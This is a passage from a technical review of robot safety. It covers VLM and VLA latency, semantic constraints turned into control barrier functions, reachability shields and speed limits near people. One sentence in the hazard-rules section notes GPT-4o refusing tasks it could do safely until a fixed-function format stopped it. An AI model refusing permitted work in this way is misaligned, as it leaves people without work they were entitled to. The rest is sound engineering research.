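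The six driving models reacted weakly or not at all. In the best case, with a pedestrian standing 2 s ahead, 62% of the plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 were still unsafe. Two of the models write out their reasoning, and they often identified the pedestrian as a hazard in it but then failed to brake. Theodoridis and colleagues also briefly trained another model, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes, changing only the part that produces its motions. It learned to brake hard, even for kinds of objects that were not in this training. This suggests that the model could already detect the hazard but had seen few examples of how to respond.

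In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) found hints of the same gap when they tested three VLA policies for robot arms on videos of household robots causing harm. When the harm appeared, internal activity changed more in the vision and language parts than in the parts that generate motion. The first movement the policies output was mostly toward the danger. This evidence is weak because about two thirds of the internal change disappeared after Vo and Phung allowed for movement in the picture, and they had no comparison with how the arms would have moved in calm scenes.

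A robot with a separate semantic layer should send a judgment such as "hand near gripper" directly to the fast layer, which can stop the arm. If the judgment goes to the VLA policy as one more input, the policy may not act on it.

### How common such hazards are

Accident videos may make fast hazards look more common than they are, because people share clips of sudden mishaps but not long recordings of a robot working without incident. In PaSBench-Video, the median time from risk start to accident is 2.1 s in clips from a collection of people's mishaps, compared with 11.9 s in clips from home cameras.

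Generated videos are no better a guide to how often these hazards occur, because their makers choose the timing. Zhao and colleagues asked for at least 4 s of visible warning in the care-facility clips. Hazards in ASIMOV-2.0 have to develop within a clip of 5 to 10 s, which excludes any that build up over minutes. Jindal and colleagues also rebalanced the hospital reports across types of injury, so the mix doesn't reflect how often each type occurs.

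Zhao and colleagues also removed accidents that nobody could have foreseen from the images or prevented once the danger was visible. They would probably have removed a clip in which a hand takes the place of a box without visible warning. The videos therefore overrepresent sudden accidents in general but leave out some of those that a slow semantic layer is least able to handle.

The video tests also don't record whether a distance sensor would have been enough. Many of the driving accidents would belong in the "fast" row of the table, but radar could have detected them. The objection is therefore right about frequency, since these videos cannot show what share of hazards defeats both layers. But that share may not be negligible. If such a hazard arose once in 10,000 hours of work, a trial of a few hundred hours would probably never encounter it, but 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year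 each would encounter about 200 a year.

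## Whether faster models would close the gap

One could argue that the mismatch is temporary because models keep getting faster. Robots will carry better chips, small models will run on them without a network connection, and a question like "is a hand near the gripper?" needs only a one-token answer. AlphaAdj, for example, already gets its score from a single pass through its model.

### Current speeds on the robot

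Recent measurements support much of this argument. According to *vla.cpp*, the VLA policy GR00T N1.6 takes about 470 ms per action chunk on a Jetson AGX Orin, one of NVIDIA's onboard computers. On Jetson Thor, the next generation, the same policy takes 57 ms with the software described in *rMuscle* (2026). The software's own method accounts for only a factor of 1.23 in that speedup.

Better software can also make models run faster on existing hardware. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports cutting the time per chunk for SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, from 807 to 488 ms on an Orin by varying how many steps the policy uses to compute its motions.

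Short answers also reduce the delay. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone model with only 256 million parameters that produces a single action token in 51 ms on an Orin and a one-sentence description in 150 ms. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter text model on the same type of computer took 12.4 s on average to write longer answers of about 335 tokens.

Image size also affects speed. The video-analysis company Vaidio ran an early, unoptimized test of NVIDIA's vision-language model Cosmos 3 Edge on Jetson Thor. The table compares these timings.

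| Model | Computer | Output or input timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteVLA-H | Orin | One action token | 51 ms |
| LiteVLA-H | Orin | One sentence | 150 ms |
| SmolVLA with AdaVLA | Orin | One action chunk | 488 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | Orin | About 335 tokens | 12.4 s |
| π0.5 with rMuscle | Thor | One action chunk | 75 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Thor | One full-HD image | 790–890 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Thor | One 640 × 480 crop | About 140 ms |

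There is room for further improvement. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate the shortest possible time for each operation in a model as

max(computations / computing speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

and add up the results. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, they get 53 ms on Jetson Thor and 3.2 ms on a B100, a data-centre processor. On Thor, the image encoder and the VLM account for 26 ms. A VLM's first token is ready at the end of that pass, so a one-token verdict from a model of this size might take little longer. These are best cases. On a desktop graphics card, a well-tuned program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

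However, developers may use the added speed to run larger models. Jiang and colleagues find that latency grows roughly in proportion to model size. A 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 would run at only 2.1 passes per second on Thor, compared with 19 for the original. A nearby server with a B100 would avoid this limit, but over a 4G connection to a distant data centre, even the original would take 273 ms.

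### Time outside the model's answer

A small model can produce a short answer about a small image in less than 0.2 s on a robot today. A robot's reaction time also includes delays that this figure leaves out.

Processing the image and the prompt accounts for 94% of LiteVLA-H's time to its first token, so a shorter answer could save very little. A smaller image saves more, but a 640 × 480 crop contains only 15% of the pixels in a full-HD image. Some other program has to choose that crop, and a hand outside it cannot affect the verdict. A high token rate doesn't guarantee a fast verdict, because it excludes the time for image encoding and prompt processing, which NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* lists separately.

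Williams and colleagues start timing when the image and prompt are ready. They note that a drone's full reaction time also includes camera exposure, image transfer, the flight controller's schedule and the response of the motors and airframe.

A model that judges video may have to wait much longer for its input than one that judges a single image. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* describes an alert mode in which a VLM answers a yes-or-no question with one token. The software first collects 80 frames over 10 s, and NVIDIA measures latency from the moment this clip is complete. If each clip starts where the last one ended and a hand appears at a random moment, 5 s pass on average before the latency measurement begins. This delay may be acceptable for a security camera, but a robot arm would need much shorter or overlapping clips.

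### Speed and the quality of judgment

Jindal and colleagues found in 2025 that smaller, faster models generally scored lower on physical safety, a difference they call the latency gap. In one part of ASIMOV-2.0, models read 319 short accounts of dangerous situations and judged which injury was most likely and how severe it would be. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on the type of injury and 88.7% on whether the risk was highly severe. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on type and 19% lower on severity, and GPT-5 nano scored 5% and 17% lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 by smaller margins.

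Size cannot be the whole explanation, since nano is smaller than mini but did better on the type of injury. The test also used only text, so it doesn't measure how well a small model recognizes a hand in an image.

In another part of the benchmark, models had to point to suitable objects in images while obeying a rule such as a weight limit, and they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Reasoning before answering reduced violations, especially for small models. These are the models fast enough for a robot, but reasoning slows them down.

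The reasoning can be shortened, though. Jindal and colleagues trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 examples to list the objects and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. Its reasoning became half as long on average, and it broke fewer rules than any major model they tested. At the 8.1 ms per token quoted earlier for Jetson Thor, cutting 200 tokens of reasoning to 100 would save 0.8 s. The same generator produced the training and test examples, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

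Later results suggest that a model can be fast without judging safety poorly. Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its faster models, according to the model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Hansen and Xu report that it outperforms other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also report that it is nearly as good as much larger models at finding when an event occurs in a video, and four times as fast.

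But the model card forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical work, and developers access it through an online service. Google's on-robot model outputs only motions. Its card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends combining it with an embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, for semantic safety. It also recommends safety functions built into the hardware and separate controllers for avoiding collisions. Google's July 2026 release therefore has no model that both runs on the robot and returns safety verdicts.

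Speeding up a given model often makes its output cruder, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the task. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, success in a moving scene rises with the quality of the actions and falls with

z = Dω

where D is the delay from image to action and ω is how fast the surroundings change. They tested a small policy on simulated physics tasks, adding the delays they had measured on a low-power onboard computer. In a catching task, the policy succeeded 95% of the time when it computed its actions in one step and 50% when it used five. With no delay, five steps were slightly better than one. In a running task, five steps were better even with the delay, with 84% success compared with 67%. A hand arriving beside a gripper is more like the catching task.

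Xu and colleagues provide further evidence that speed matters. Across their eight VLMs, average latency accounted for 78% of the variation in collisions, and latency multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93%, though eight models are too few to establish that latency causes collisions. Speed also has limits, because even in the paused episodes, where latency is in effect zero, the VLMs seldom finished without a safety incident.

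### How fresh the VLM's output must be

In Asynchronous Robot Policies (ARP), Dey and colleagues leave the VLM slow and instead train a fast policy to act on the VLM's latest stored output.

The VLM processes a camera image and the instruction. An adapter then compresses its internal activations into a block of numbers of fixed size, called the semantic memory. The fast policy combines the latest memory with current camera images and the robot's current state to produce an action chunk:

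actions = π(I_t, s_t, M_τ, d, ℓ)

Here I_t and s_t are the images and robot state at time t, and M_τ is the memory computed from the image taken at time τ. The memory's age is d = t − τ, and ℓ is the fast policy's computing time. On an A6000, a workstation graphics card, the fast policy takes 55 ms. The VLM takes 64 to 125 ms depending on its size, but the fast policy never waits for it.

During training, Dey and colleagues paired current images with memories from earlier in the same demonstration, choosing the age at random up to a maximum. They then ran the VLM at different rates on simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates over 500 episodes for each combination. If a step lasts 0.05 s, as in another of their simulations, 40 steps take 2 s.

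| Greatest age in training | VLM synchronized | 5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

All four policies had the same architecture. The first failed at low update rates because it had never learned to use old memories, even though those memories still held enough information for the task. With suitable training, one update every 2 s was enough. This makes sense for picking up a bowl, because the instruction and the identity of the bowl stay the same throughout the episode. If the bowl moves, the fast policy's own cameras show its new position.

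In a separate test, the target object, such as a bowl, jumped 5 cm sideways when the gripper came within 10 cm of it. ARP succeeded in 51.5% of these episodes, compared with 9.5% for a similar policy that waits for its VLM. ARP succeeded in 89.4% of episodes without the jump, so even the fast policy often failed to recover after the jump.

None of these tests changed what an object was or brought a person into the scene. If a hand replaces the box, a memory computed before the hand arrived contains no sign of it. The fast policy's cameras show the hand, but the policy may not stop unless its training included such cases. Training on old memories might also teach a policy to give the memory less weight, which would weaken its response to a fresh warning. Dey and colleagues did not test this, but they suspect that the training instead leads the VLM to anticipate what comes next.

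ARP makes a good case for using a slower, better VLM when its judgments stay valid for a long time. Average success rose from 84.8% with a 1-billion-parameter VLM to 89.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For a judgment such as "this cup is glass", the extra accuracy matters far more than a faster answer.

### From 2 s to 0.2 s

To prevent harm, the robot must react and stop within the available time. Suppose the VLM starts each judgment as soon as it finishes the last, so that P = L. The longest reaction time is then 2L, and prevention is certain only if

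available time ≥ 2L + T_s

For an arm that stops in 0.3 s, cutting L from 2 s to 0.2 s lowers this threshold from 4.3 s to 0.7 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.9 m in 4.3 s and 1.1 m in 0.7 s.

The next table gives the chance that the arm stops in time if the VLM recognizes the hazard in the first image that shows it. Everyone moves at 1.6 m/s except the child, whose reach takes half a second. The calculation leaves out the arm's own movement.

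| Hazard | Available time | L = 2 s | L = 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person comes into view 5 m away | 3.1 s | 41% | 100% |
| Child runs in from a doorway 3 m away | 1.9 s | 0% | 100% |
| Person comes into view 2 m away | 1.25 s | 0% | 100% |
| Person steps out from behind a cupboard 1 m away | 0.63 s | 0% | 63% |
| Child already in the kitchen reaches for a pan the arm is moving | 0.5 s | 0% | 0% |
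| Hand reaches toward the gripper from 0.3 m away | 0.19 s | 0% | 0% |

A tenfold cut in latency is therefore a large gain for hazards that leave about 0.7 to 4.3 s to respond. A distance sensor could already stop the arm when an adult approaches, so the faster VLM adds most when the right response depends on interpreting the scene, such as when a child rather than the cook runs toward the stove.

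The stopping time limits any further gain. Halving L again to 0.1 s would just let the robot stop in time for the child's reach, but even a VLM with zero latency could not stop the arm before the hand 0.3 m away reached it. A robot that takes longer to stop benefits less from a faster VLM. If a humanoid takes 1 s to stop, a VLM with L = 0.2 s prevents contact with the person 2 m away only 25% of the time.

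A faster VLM also does not lengthen the available time, which starts only when the hazard becomes visible. It cannot detect a child while the counter hides them, or judge from an image the weight of a steel apple that looks real. For the hand 0.3 m from the gripper, the arm must already be moving slowly enough to stop within 0.19 s, or gently enough that contact does no harm.

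## Constraints worked out before they are needed

A slow model doesn't delay the robot if it finishes before the robot needs the answer. A VLM can spend a minute working out that a full cup must stay away from a laptop, as long as it finishes before the arm picks up the cup. If the result is a rule that the fast layer can check at every step, the arm can move without waiting for the VLM.

The rule "do not carry the full cup over the laptop" applies as long as the cup is full. But someone could move the laptop at any moment, so the robot has to update the laptop's location with every new sensor reading. Several systems now turn rules like this into limits on motion, and they differ mainly in how often they update the rules and the object locations.

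### From a sentence to a corrected command

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues introduced the approach in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, using a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Their system first maps the scene from 50 to 200 colour and depth images. It separates the objects, labels each one from a list of indoor categories, and merges the views into one 3D point cloud per object.

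The system then asks the language model GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and one object in the scene at a time. It asks whether holding the first object above, under or around the second is unsafe, whether the arm needs extra caution nearby, and whether the gripper may rotate. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The system asks about each position several times and takes the majority answer.

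To turn "above the laptop" into a region, the software copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits smooth shapes around the original and copied points. The result is a column standing on the laptop. A function g equals 1 on the column's surface and is greater than 1 outside it, so

h = g − 1

can serve as the CBF.

The filter runs 45 times a second. Each time, it changes the requested joint velocities as little as possible to satisfy the CBF condition for the column and the limits on collisions and joint angles. Suppose, for simplicity, that the side of the column is flat, h is the distance to it in metres, and α(h) = 2h. The cup is 0.1 m away, and the operator requests 0.4 m/s toward the column and 0.3 m/s along it. The condition permits only 0.2 m/s toward the column, so the filter halves that speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At the boundary, only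 the sideways motion remains, and the cup moves around the laptop.

The answer "caution" changes α, which sets the permitted speed of approach. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced h² with h²/4, which cuts that speed to a quarter. The filter penalizes rotation that tilts the cup but doesn't forbid it, because another hard limit could leave the filter with no permitted command.

With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it violated none, in this scene or any other. However, GPT-4o had produced the semantic constraints used in this count, so the result shows that the filter enforced those constraints but not whether they were complete.

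Brunke and colleagues tested the rules separately against a list of more than 50 constraints they had written beforehand. GPT-4o found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were not on the list. When a single prompt covered everything, it found 78%, and 71% of its proposals were not on the list. They had adjusted the prompt using the same data, so results in a new kitchen may be worse. Unnecessary constraints can block harmless motions. They didn't slow people down in a small bottle-moving study, though, where operators completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it.

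### How often the rules and locations change

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) applies the idea to wheeled robots that take safety instructions from people. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VLSA-AEGIS, the CBF filter for VLA policies. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system in which a VLM writes new rules while the robot is moving.

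| System | New rules | New locations | Fast check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Before the motion, for each scene and held object | None after the initial map | 45 times a second |
| Feng and colleagues | When a person gives an instruction | At a fixed camera rate | Every control step, taking 2 or 10 ms |
| VLSA-AEGIS | Once, at the start | None after the start | 20 times a second, taking 0.36 ms |
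| CORE | Continually, taking 4.4 s each time | Continually, taking 0.75 s on average | Every control step, taking 40 ms on average |

In Feng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o turns an instruction such as "don't go under the standing desk" into a short form listing the constraint type, the object, a buffer distance and any speed limits. After that, the robot needs only its cameras, which locate the desk, and a filter that simulates dozens of possible control sequences and scores each by its smallest safety margin.

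In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed its instructions in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of instruction, compared with 0% to 80% with a filter that only avoided collisions. Vague instructions like "be extra careful near stairs" made the robot overcautious, so it always stayed safe but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. GPT-4o translated 52 of 60 instructions correctly and asked for clarification of the other eight, which a robot has time to do before it sets off.

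VLSA-AEGIS gives its VLM the narrower task of identifying the one object most likely to get in the arm's way. A detector finds that object in the image, and the software fits an ellipsoid around its 3D points. A CBF then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, apart from the first. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles onto the objects it was meant to pick up.

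Collisions still occurred in 22% of episodes, even though the CBF never became negative in the runs that Hu and colleagues plotted. They attribute the collisions to the steps before the filter. The VLM may name the wrong object, or the detector may mark the wrong part of the image. A clean-up step discards the farthest 20% of the object's points to remove noise, which can leave the ellipsoid too small. The arm can also hit something with a part other than the gripper, which the filter doesn't cover. The guarantee applies only to the two ellipsoids, so any part of a bottle that sticks out of its ellipsoid is unprotected.

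CORE is for places where nobody has given the robot rules. Its VLM might respond to an image of a hospital corridor with AROUND(wet_floor_sign), or to a row of traffic cones with BETWEEN(cone). A segmentation network finds these objects, depth measurements place them on a grid, and a CBF keeps the robot out of the forbidden cells. CORE handled 95% of 60 simulated runs correctly. In half of these runs, the goal would have led the robot into danger, and CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of that half. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, it succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs.

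Ravichandran and colleagues also tried having a language model write the rules before deployment, without seeing the site. With the rest of the system unchanged, this version stopped only 16.6% of the dangerous runs. The generic rules worked mainly for obvious cases, such as prominent hazard signs.

### CORE's 90% guarantee

CORE includes a theorem that the probability of the robot ever entering an unsafe region is at most some δ. This guarantee depends on how many opportunities the VLM has to detect a hazard before the robot reaches it.

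Ravichandran and colleagues assume that each judgment has about a 75% chance of detecting an unsafe region ahead, a cautious figure based on a measured rate of 85%. They also assume a top speed of 0.35 m/s and about 3 s per judgment. The robot then covers 1.05 m per judgment and gets three chances to detect a hazard 4 m away. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is 0.25³, or 1.6%. Their full calculation covers a whole route and counts detections that come late. With it, they certify δ = 10%, so at least 90% of routes should be safe.

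Independence is a generous assumption, as they acknowledge, because a VLM tends to repeat its mistakes from one image to the next. In the extreme case, where the VLM always fails in a quarter of settings and never in the others, extra images don't help and the guarantee drops to 75%.

The assumed timing is also optimistic. In the paper's measurements, the VLM took 4.37 s and locating the objects took another 0.75 s. If each judgment starts when the last one ends, the robot covers 1.8 m per judgment and gets only two chances in 4 m. The probability of missing twice in a row is 6.3%, four times the probability of missing three times in a row. The robot would have to slow to 0.26 m/s to get a third chance. In two of the 60 simulated runs, the VLM overlooked a hazard at a critical moment, and its later, correct answers came too late.

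The theorem doesn't cover a person who steps in front of the robot, because it assumes that no update makes the robot's current position unsafe. CORE also discards all depth measurements within 3 m, since nearby objects block the camera's view and make the VLM's answers less reliable. Someone who steps out from behind a door 2 m away is therefore missing from the semantic map. Even beyond 3 m, the map can be slow to change because it marks a cell as safe if at least half of the points ever recorded there were safe. A cell that has been clear in many images stays marked as safe for a while after somebody stops there.

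### When the laptop moves

If someone pushes the laptop 30 cm while the arm is carrying the cup, the rule still holds, but a filter that mapped the table only at the start keeps the cup away from the laptop's old position and lets it pass over the new one.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured the effect of such outdated locations on collisions. They extended the VLSA-AEGIS benchmark with scenes in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 s and then stops. One filter kept the obstacle's location from the start of the episode, as VLSA-AEGIS does. Their filter, KNOWS, updated the locations at every control step. The table averages their published collision rates across four groups of tasks.

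| Filter | Stationary obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Location fixed at the start | 21% | 71% |
| Location updated at every step | 27% | 27% |

The fixed location worked slightly better when obstacles were stationary, because it came directly from the simulator and had no measurement error. When obstacles moved, the same filter was hardly better than no filter.

KNOWS can update this quickly because it doesn't use a VLM. Its only rule is that the arm may touch the object it is reaching for and nothing else. It identifies that object from the VLA policy's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image matter most for the next action. Reading them takes 0.8 ms. Locating all the objects and correcting the command bring the total to 49 ms, just under the 50 ms between commands. To save time, KNOWS updates only the centre of each object,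 so a bottle that falls over keeps its upright outline.

A robot could attach the column above the laptop to a location tracked in this way. With an image every 50 ms and about 50 ms of processing, the location is never more than about 0.1 s old. If somebody shoves the laptop at 0.5 m/s, the column is off by at most about 5 cm, which a fixed margin can cover.

### A rule as input to a learned filter

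The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses no explicit map. At every step, the vision-language part of π0.5 compresses the current camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" into a list of numbers, the latent representation. A small network called the critic then estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it carries out the proposed action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The idea comes from reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can still get to. If the estimate is too low, the filter replaces the action.

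The filter can replace an unsafe action in two ways. Direct switching uses the output of a second network trained to maximize safety. This takes about 43 ms per step, nearly all of it spent processing the images and the sentence, and fits within the 50 ms available at 20 commands per second. The other method generates up to 200 candidate actions, scores them all and chooses the safe one closest to the original. This search takes about 220 ms, more than four times the available time. The simulator waited for the search to finish, but a real arm could not. Both timings come from a powerful server, so an onboard computer would probably be slower.

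The faster method was about as safe in most tests. In one task, the arm had to put a block in a goal area without touching the objects named in the sentence. Without a filter, it hit one of them in 76% of episodes. The search reduced this to 46% and direct switching to 44%, but task success fell from 100% to 40% with the search and 46% with direct switching. The search did better when the arm had to stack three blocks in a given order, with 52% success compared with 33% for direct switching.

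The filter responds to the sentence. When the controller steered the arm straight at an object, the arm touched it in 26% of trials if the sentence named that object and in 74% if it didn't. With objects that were not in the training data, the arm hit the named one in 52% of trials. The filter uses new images at every step, so a moving bottle needs no separate tracking. But an arm that still hits the bottle in nearly half of all episodes needs other safeguards, and Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter provides no guarantees.

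### Dangers missing from the list

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system that shows a VLM the task and one image of the scene before the arm moves. The VLM either refuses the task, for instance if it involves putting a metal cup in a microwave, or lists pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as cup, laptop and "avoid above". They also tested how often current VLMs overlook a hazard when they draw up these rules. In five runs of the system with a real arm, the cup never passed over the laptop, whereas only one run in five was safe with ordinary obstacle avoidance.

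The VLM has to choose from a fixed set of functions, so its answer is easy to convert into a forbidden region. The table shows how many hazards some of the models missed with these functions and with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Missed with an ordinary prompt | Missed with fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |
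| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% |

The functions helped GPT-4o, the model Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used on the robot, and stopped it from refusing tasks it could do safely. But several stronger models missed more hazards when they used the functions, so the format that makes a rule enforceable can evidently cause a model to omit the rule. The functions also cover only five spatial relations, so they can't express a danger that grows with time, such as a pan left on a hot stove.

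The rule itself can also go out of date. If somebody fills an empty cup while the arm is holding it, the robot has no rule about spilling, even if it tracks the laptop perfectly. It can request new rules each time it picks something up, since waiting a few seconds is usually safe then, but to know that it needs new rules while holding the cup, it would need some sign that the contents have changed.

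A system that maps the scene only once misses objects that arrive later. If somebody puts a phone on the table after the arm starts moving, the system won't have a forbidden column above it. Feng and colleagues' system could handle this better because it searches new camera images for the kind of object named in the instruction. It would give a second standing desk its own forbidden region without another call to GPT-4o, although Feng and colleagues warn that perception delays make the robot slow to respond when something appears suddenly. When a hand replaces the box, a rule such as "stay 30 cm away from hands" can be ready hours in advance, but the filter cannot apply it until something identifies the new object as a hand.

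## Conservative limits on motion between semantic updates

Until the robot has identified a new object beside its gripper, it can treat the object as a hand and move only as fast as would be safe near one. A late judgment then delays the task instead of causing an injury, because the arm needs the judgment only to speed up. The safe speed in the meantime depends on where people could move before the arm can stop.

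### Where a person could be by now

A forward reachable set contains every state that a system could be in after a given time, under stated limits on its motion. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that the exact set is usually impossible to compute. Safety software therefore computes a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the exact one.

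The simplest set of positions a person could reach comes from assuming that they can move in any direction at up to some speed u. After t seconds they could be anywhere within a circle of radius ut around the place where a sensor last located them. At 1.6 m/s, the radius is 0.16 m after 0.1 s, 1.6 m after 1 s and 2.24 m after 1.4 s, the greatest age of a verdict in the coffee example. The circle's area grows with the square of the time, reaching almost 16 m² after 1.4 s. A new measurement shrinks the circle again.

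The calculation also has to include people the sensor cannot see. If a cupboard 1 m away could hide somebody, the nearest possible person is 1 m away.

The arm prevents harm if it can always stop before this set reaches it. Thumm and colleagues count a fully stopped arm as safe even if a person walks into it, in line with the industrial standard. Without that convention, no arm could count as safe, since a person can always walk up to it.

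### A speed limit from the blind time

Suppose a sensor measures the nearest possible person at distance d. The robot is moving toward them at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a once a newer measurement shows them approaching. The blind time τ is the longest possible time between the first measurement and the start of braking. For a VLM, τ equals the worst-case reaction time, L + P.

- During the blind time, the robot covers vτ.
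- Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot covers another v²/(2a).
- The person keeps walking throughout and covers u(τ + v/a).

Together these distances must not exceed the gap:

vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a) ≤ d

This is the reasoning behind the protective separation distance, with the robot's speed as the unknown. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aτ + u)² + 2a(d − uτ)) − (aτ + u)

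The table shows the result for d = 2 m and a = 2 m/s². In the last column the hazard is stationary, so u is zero.

| Blind time | Limit for a person walking at 1.6 m/s | Limit for a stationary hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.46 m/s | 2.64 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.80 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.22 m/s | 1.46 m/s |
| 1.25 s | 0 | 1.27 m/s |
| 2 s | 0 | 0.90 m/s |

With a blind time of 1.25 s, the person can cover the whole 2 m before the robot begins to brake, so the robot must not move toward them at all. Better brakes hardly help when the blind time is long. At 1 s, the person can cover 1.6 m, and even a robot that could stop instantly would be limited to 0.4 m/s.

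A slow VLM is much more useful for stationary hazards, such as a wet floor, than for moving ones. With a blind time of 1 s, the robot can approach a stationary hazard as fast as it could approach a walking person with a blind time of 0.1 s. The top speed that Ravichandran and colleagues assume for CORE also suits only stationary hazards.

### What the fast sensor has to assume

A robot can therefore work at a useful speed near people only if a sensor much faster than a VLM, such as a laser scanner or depth camera, measures its distance from them. But the robot then has to apply the limit for people to any moving object that has not yet been identified, so it gives a rolling ball as much clearance as a child.

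The VLM can then lift the restriction for particular objects. If it identifies a box, the arm may pass close to that box as long as a tracker has followed it continuously since the image was taken. An object that vanishes and reappears, or suddenly changes shape, has to count as unidentified again. Identifying a person late is harmless because the arm was already allowing for one, but wrongly identifying something as a box is still dangerous.

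Restrictions should also outlast the image that led to them. When a robot swerves to avoid somebody, its camera may turn away from them, and the next image then shows no reason for caution. Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj therefore ties each VLM score to the obstacle that currently constrains the robot most. The controller keeps the score while that encounter continues, even if the obstacle leaves the camera's view.

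Tracking a hazard's position takes little computation. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, fits an ellipsoid around a hazard once and then shifts its centre by following small image patches from frame to frame. The safety check that uses this ellipsoid finishes within 2.2 ms in 99% of cases, while one call to the VLA policy takes 177 ms even after Agarwal shortened the policy's computation. In simulations with six kinds of hazard motion, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. But the ellipsoid marks only the hazard's current position. If the hazard is a person, the limits on the arm's motion also have to account for where the person could be by the time the arm stops.

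### A stop verified before every step

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built this allowance into a shield for a slow learned policy. The policy chose a new target for the arm's joints five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The shield plans one 4 ms step toward the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
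2. It computes the space that each part of the arm will sweep until then, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach at up to 2 m/s.
3. If none of these spaces overlap, the arm takes the step. If any do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and the shield allows a step only after verifying that the arm can stop safely afterward. By induction, the arm can always stop in time, however slow or mistaken the policy is. Each check took 0.5 ms on average, partly because the shield represents limbs and arm segments as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), which are easy to test for overlap.

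Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works there with a wrench. The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's direct path, and only the shielded policy learned to go around them.

SARA shield (Thumm et al., 2024) also lets the arm touch people if the contact is gentle enough. It calculates the kinetic energy of a possible contact and compares it with a limit for the body part. The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the person against something or would only push them aside. For a hand and a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if the arm can clamp it. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, as in one of the experiments, these limits correspond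 to 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. With a blunt tool, the clamping limit for a hand is 0.49 joules, or 0.48 m/s. Before the arm moves, a VLM could judge whether the tool is sharp.

Thumm and colleagues compared safety rules by recording six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulating a robot arm moving among them. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that ignored the people.

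| Rule | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when any body part is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

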